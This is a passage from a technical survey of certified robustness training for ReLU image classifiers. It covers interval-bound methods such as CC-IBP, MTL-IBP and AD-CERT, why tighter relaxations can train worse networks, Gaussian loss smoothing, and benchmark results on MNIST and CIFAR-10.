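At an attack point the margin is at least p*, and the interval bound is at most p*. Several later methods train on something in between. One of them, CC-IBP, takes a weighted average of the two for each rival. If x′ is the attack point, gⱼ the interval bound and α a number between 0 and 1, then

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(−(1 − α)mⱼ(x′) − αgⱼ)).

Setting α = 0 gives training against attacks, and α = 1 gives interval training. In the three-neuron example the average is 1/4 − αa, which happens to equal d* at α = 1/2. In general the average may lie above p*, so the loss no longer guarantees anything about the worst case. This is acceptable because a sound verifier checks the network after training. The verifier can also use tighter bounds and split the problem into cases, so the network doesn't have to be easy to certify using only intervals.

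MTL-IBP averages the two losses instead of the margins:

(1 − α) × (loss at the attack point) + α × (loss at the interval bound).

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) proves that, for a convex loss such as cross-entropy, the MTL-IBP loss is never lower than the CC-IBP loss at the same α. SABR computes interval bounds over a small box that contains the attack point, and the size of the box plays the role of α.

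Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, which is a network of the same design trained only against attacks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the new network on the CC-IBP loss and also trains it to match the teacher's last hidden activations. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP with a penalty on the difference between the new network's class probabilities for the attacked image and the teacher's for the clean image.

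Melis and colleagues also varied α from 0.05 down to 0.0005 on TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs. Clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose as α fell. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply once the interval term had too little weight to keep the network easy to bound.

### Tighter relaxations can train worse networks

Training with a tighter relaxation often gives lower certified accuracy, as Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. Yet in theory, as they state in a theorem, if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best network for it must have at least as high a certified accuracy as the best network for the other. This is because the tighter relaxation certifies every input that the looser one certifies, whatever the weights. The table gives the percentage of images certified when the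 same relaxation was used for training and certification, at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Jovanović and colleagues measured tightness separately, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius for an MNIST network with ordinary training.

| Relaxation | Tightness | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8 | 29.0 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 | 20.0 |
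| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4 | 24.3 |
| DeepZ (Wong and Kolter's bound) | 3.00 | 69.8 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | out of memory |

CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden ranges and a backward pass for the output. hBox uses intervals only for unstable neurons and keeps exact linear expressions for the others. hBox is provably tighter than plain intervals, so the theorem applies to it, and its lower scores must come from gradient descent failing to find good weights. The pattern has exceptions, such as a fully connected Fashion-MNIST network on which CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and intervals 40.4%.

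Jovanović and colleagues blame two properties of the bound as a function of the weights. The first is discontinuity. For example, a network with a single weight w might compute ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x in [−1, 1]. CROWN bounds a ReLU with input in [l, u] from below by a line of slope 0 if |l| ≥ u and slope 1 otherwise. For w between −1 and 0, the slope is 0 and the bound is 1. For w just above 0, the slope is 1 and the bound is w, so the bound drops from 1 to 0 as w passes zero. At w = 0.05 the gradient points towards larger w, but decreasing w by 0.05 would raise the bound to 1. The true minimum and the triangle relaxation's bound both stay at 1 for all these w, so CROWN's rule for choosing the slope causes the jump.

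hBox jumps when a neuron becomes stable. For ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), with a separate neuron for each term, its bound is −1 − w while the neurons are unstable and 0 once w reaches 1. At w = 0.9 the gradient favours a smaller w, away from the nearby point where the bound becomes exact.

DeepZ has no jumps, but it has high sensitivity. Its slopes u/(u − l) are ratios that depend on the weights, and each layer combines the ratios from earlier layers. If the first layer's weights shift by δ in a fixed direction, interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. With two hidden layers of 100 neurons, DeepZ's bounds are, in the worst case, ratios of polynomials in δ of degree up to 60,000. Functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

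To test the explanation, Jovanović and colleagues traced the bounds of a trained MNIST network while shifting its first-layer weights. The bounds jumped for hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP, but not for intervals or DeepZ. Changing the initialisation, optimiser or learning rate did not alter their conclusions. But the five relaxations differ in many ways, so an association across them is limited evidence about the cause.

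In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately loosened interval bounds. One version widened every range by 1 at each end. Others widened it by a varying amount of up to 1, which made the bounds tighter than in the first version but added jumps. Certified accuracy on MNIST was 80.0% without jumps, 81.8% with a few and 57.0% with very many. Frequent jumps can therefore badly harm training, while a few did less harm than the extra looseness. The researchers also modified the existing relaxations to remove jumps or reduce sensitivity, but these changes often made another property worse, and no modified relaxation did better than plain intervals.

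*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* reports that training with intervals brings interval bounds closer to the exact ones, while training without them does not. Loose bounds penalise cancelling weights more heavily, as the example with a shows, which may be part of their advantage.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sensitivity are the obstacle, removing them should let tighter bounds outperform looser ones in training. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller et al., 2024) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average when Gaussian noise is added to them. This average is continuous and differentiable even where the original loss jumps. For the network ReLU(x + w) + 1 at w = 0.05, the ordinary gradient of CROWN's bound is 1. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the gradient of the smoothed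 bound is about −2.8, which correctly points towards smaller w.

Their first method estimates this gradient from loss values alone, by comparing the losses after pairs of opposite changes to the weights. The table shows the percentage of images that a branch-and-bound verifier certified for a small convolutional network.

| Data and radius | Intervals, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | Intervals, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
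|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With smoothing, CROWN does better than intervals in every row, which supports the explanation. But at the two larger radii, intervals with ordinary gradients still give the best result, and smoothing made CROWN slightly worse on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The estimate may be part of the reason, since each step explores only 128 directions in weight space.

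The second method is up to 40 times faster. It averages ordinary gradients at two randomly changed sets of weights. Ordinary gradients do not include the effect of jumps in the loss, so this average may not match the gradient of the smoothed loss. In the example with w = 0.05, the average has an expected value of about 0.7, which points the wrong way. Good results from this method are therefore weaker evidence that jumps were the problem.

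Training with CROWN's bounds and averaged gradients gave good results at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, it led to 59.34% certified accuracy with networks of 1.25 million parameters, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP. But MTL-IBP reached 63.24% with a network of 17.2 million parameters, which would take too much computation to train with CROWN's bounds. Tighter bounds can thus produce a better network of a given size, while interval bounds make it practical to train a larger one.

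### Current results on CIFAR-10

The table compares recent methods with one that trains only against attacks. All the networks are seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks. The numbers are percentages of test images. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks.

| Training | Radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks only | 2/255 | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
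| CC-IBP | 2/255 | 79.83 | 69.03 | 63.51 |
| CC-Dist | 2/255 | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
| AD-CERT | 2/255 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| Attacks only | 8/255 | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| CC-IBP | 8/255 | 54.13 | 36.06 | 34.89 |
| CC-Dist | 8/255 | 55.18 | 36.40 | 35.05 |
| AD-CERT | 8/255 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

De Palma reports the CC-IBP and CC-Dist results as averages over six training runs. He used the networks trained only on attacks as teachers, and certified them on just the first 500 test images, with up to ten minutes of branch and bound per image. Melis and colleagues tried ten images for each of their teachers and certified none. Certification is easier at a smaller radius. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, De Palma's verifier certified 17.4% of 500 images for a network trained only on attacks.

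At 8/255, the certified accuracy of CC-Dist is 1.35 percentage points below its accuracy under attack. A perfect verifier could add no more than that, so any larger gain at this radius requires a more robust network. At 2/255 the difference is about 6 points, and a tighter bound could still raise certified accuracy.

Progress at the larger radius has been slow. Interval training alone gives a certified accuracy of 35.28% at 8/255, barely half a point below AD-CERT, although its clean accuracy is only 48.51%. Comparisons between the newer methods depend heavily on tuning. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist at 2/255 in their own set-up, they got a certified accuracy of 59.80%, 4.6 points below De Palma's average. That difference is larger than any between the three newer methods in the table, though Melis and colleagues note that more tuning of the settings and the teacher might have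 narrowed it.

Kaulen and colleagues argue against comparing methods at a single setting. They automatically searched each method's settings for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy. Most methods improved on their published results, and recent advances were smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially at large radii. No method was best throughout, but SABR generally did well where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

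### What certifiability costs

On MNIST, AD-CERT's clean accuracy is slightly lower than its teacher's, by 0.22 points at radius 0.1 and 0.58 at radius 0.3, and at the larger radius it is more accurate than the teacher under attack. On CIFAR-10, CC-Dist's clean accuracy is nearly 7 points lower than its teacher's at radius 2/255 and 23 points lower at 8/255.

Robustness itself may not require this loss of accuracy, since the teachers have higher accuracy both on clean images and under attack. Almost no certificates exist for the CIFAR-10 teachers, so they could be much less robust than their accuracy under attack suggests. This is less likely given that an exact solver showed that the smaller MNIST networks Salman and colleagues trained against attacks were robust on many uncertified images.

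Comparing certified networks avoids the uncertainty. At 2/255, interval training alone gives a clean accuracy of 67.49%, and an attack shows that the network is robust on at most 56.10% of the images. CC-IBP gives 79.83% clean accuracy and certificates for 63.51%. The second network is more accurate and more robust, so robustness cannot explain why the first network's clean accuracy is 12 points lower. Requiring tight interval bounds is the more likely cause.

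SortNet is not a ReLU network, and its design guarantees that no output changes by more than the largest change to an input. At a radius of 8/255, its clean accuracy is 54.84% and its certified accuracy is 40.39%. AD-CERT has a slightly lower clean accuracy and is robust on at most 36.69% of the images. De Palma suggests that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that an accurate and robust classifier has a close ReLU approximation that intervals can certify wherever its margins are large enough. However, that network may be very large, and the theorem does not show that gradient descent can find it. Larger networks do seem to perform better in practice. In Balauca and colleagues' results for interval training at 2/255, increasing the network from 281,000 to 17.2 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 54.92% to 67.49% and certified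 accuracy from 45.36% to 55.99%.

Baader and colleagues' negative result about the maximum of two numbers does not explain the lost accuracy either, because it concerns exact bounds and certification does not require them.
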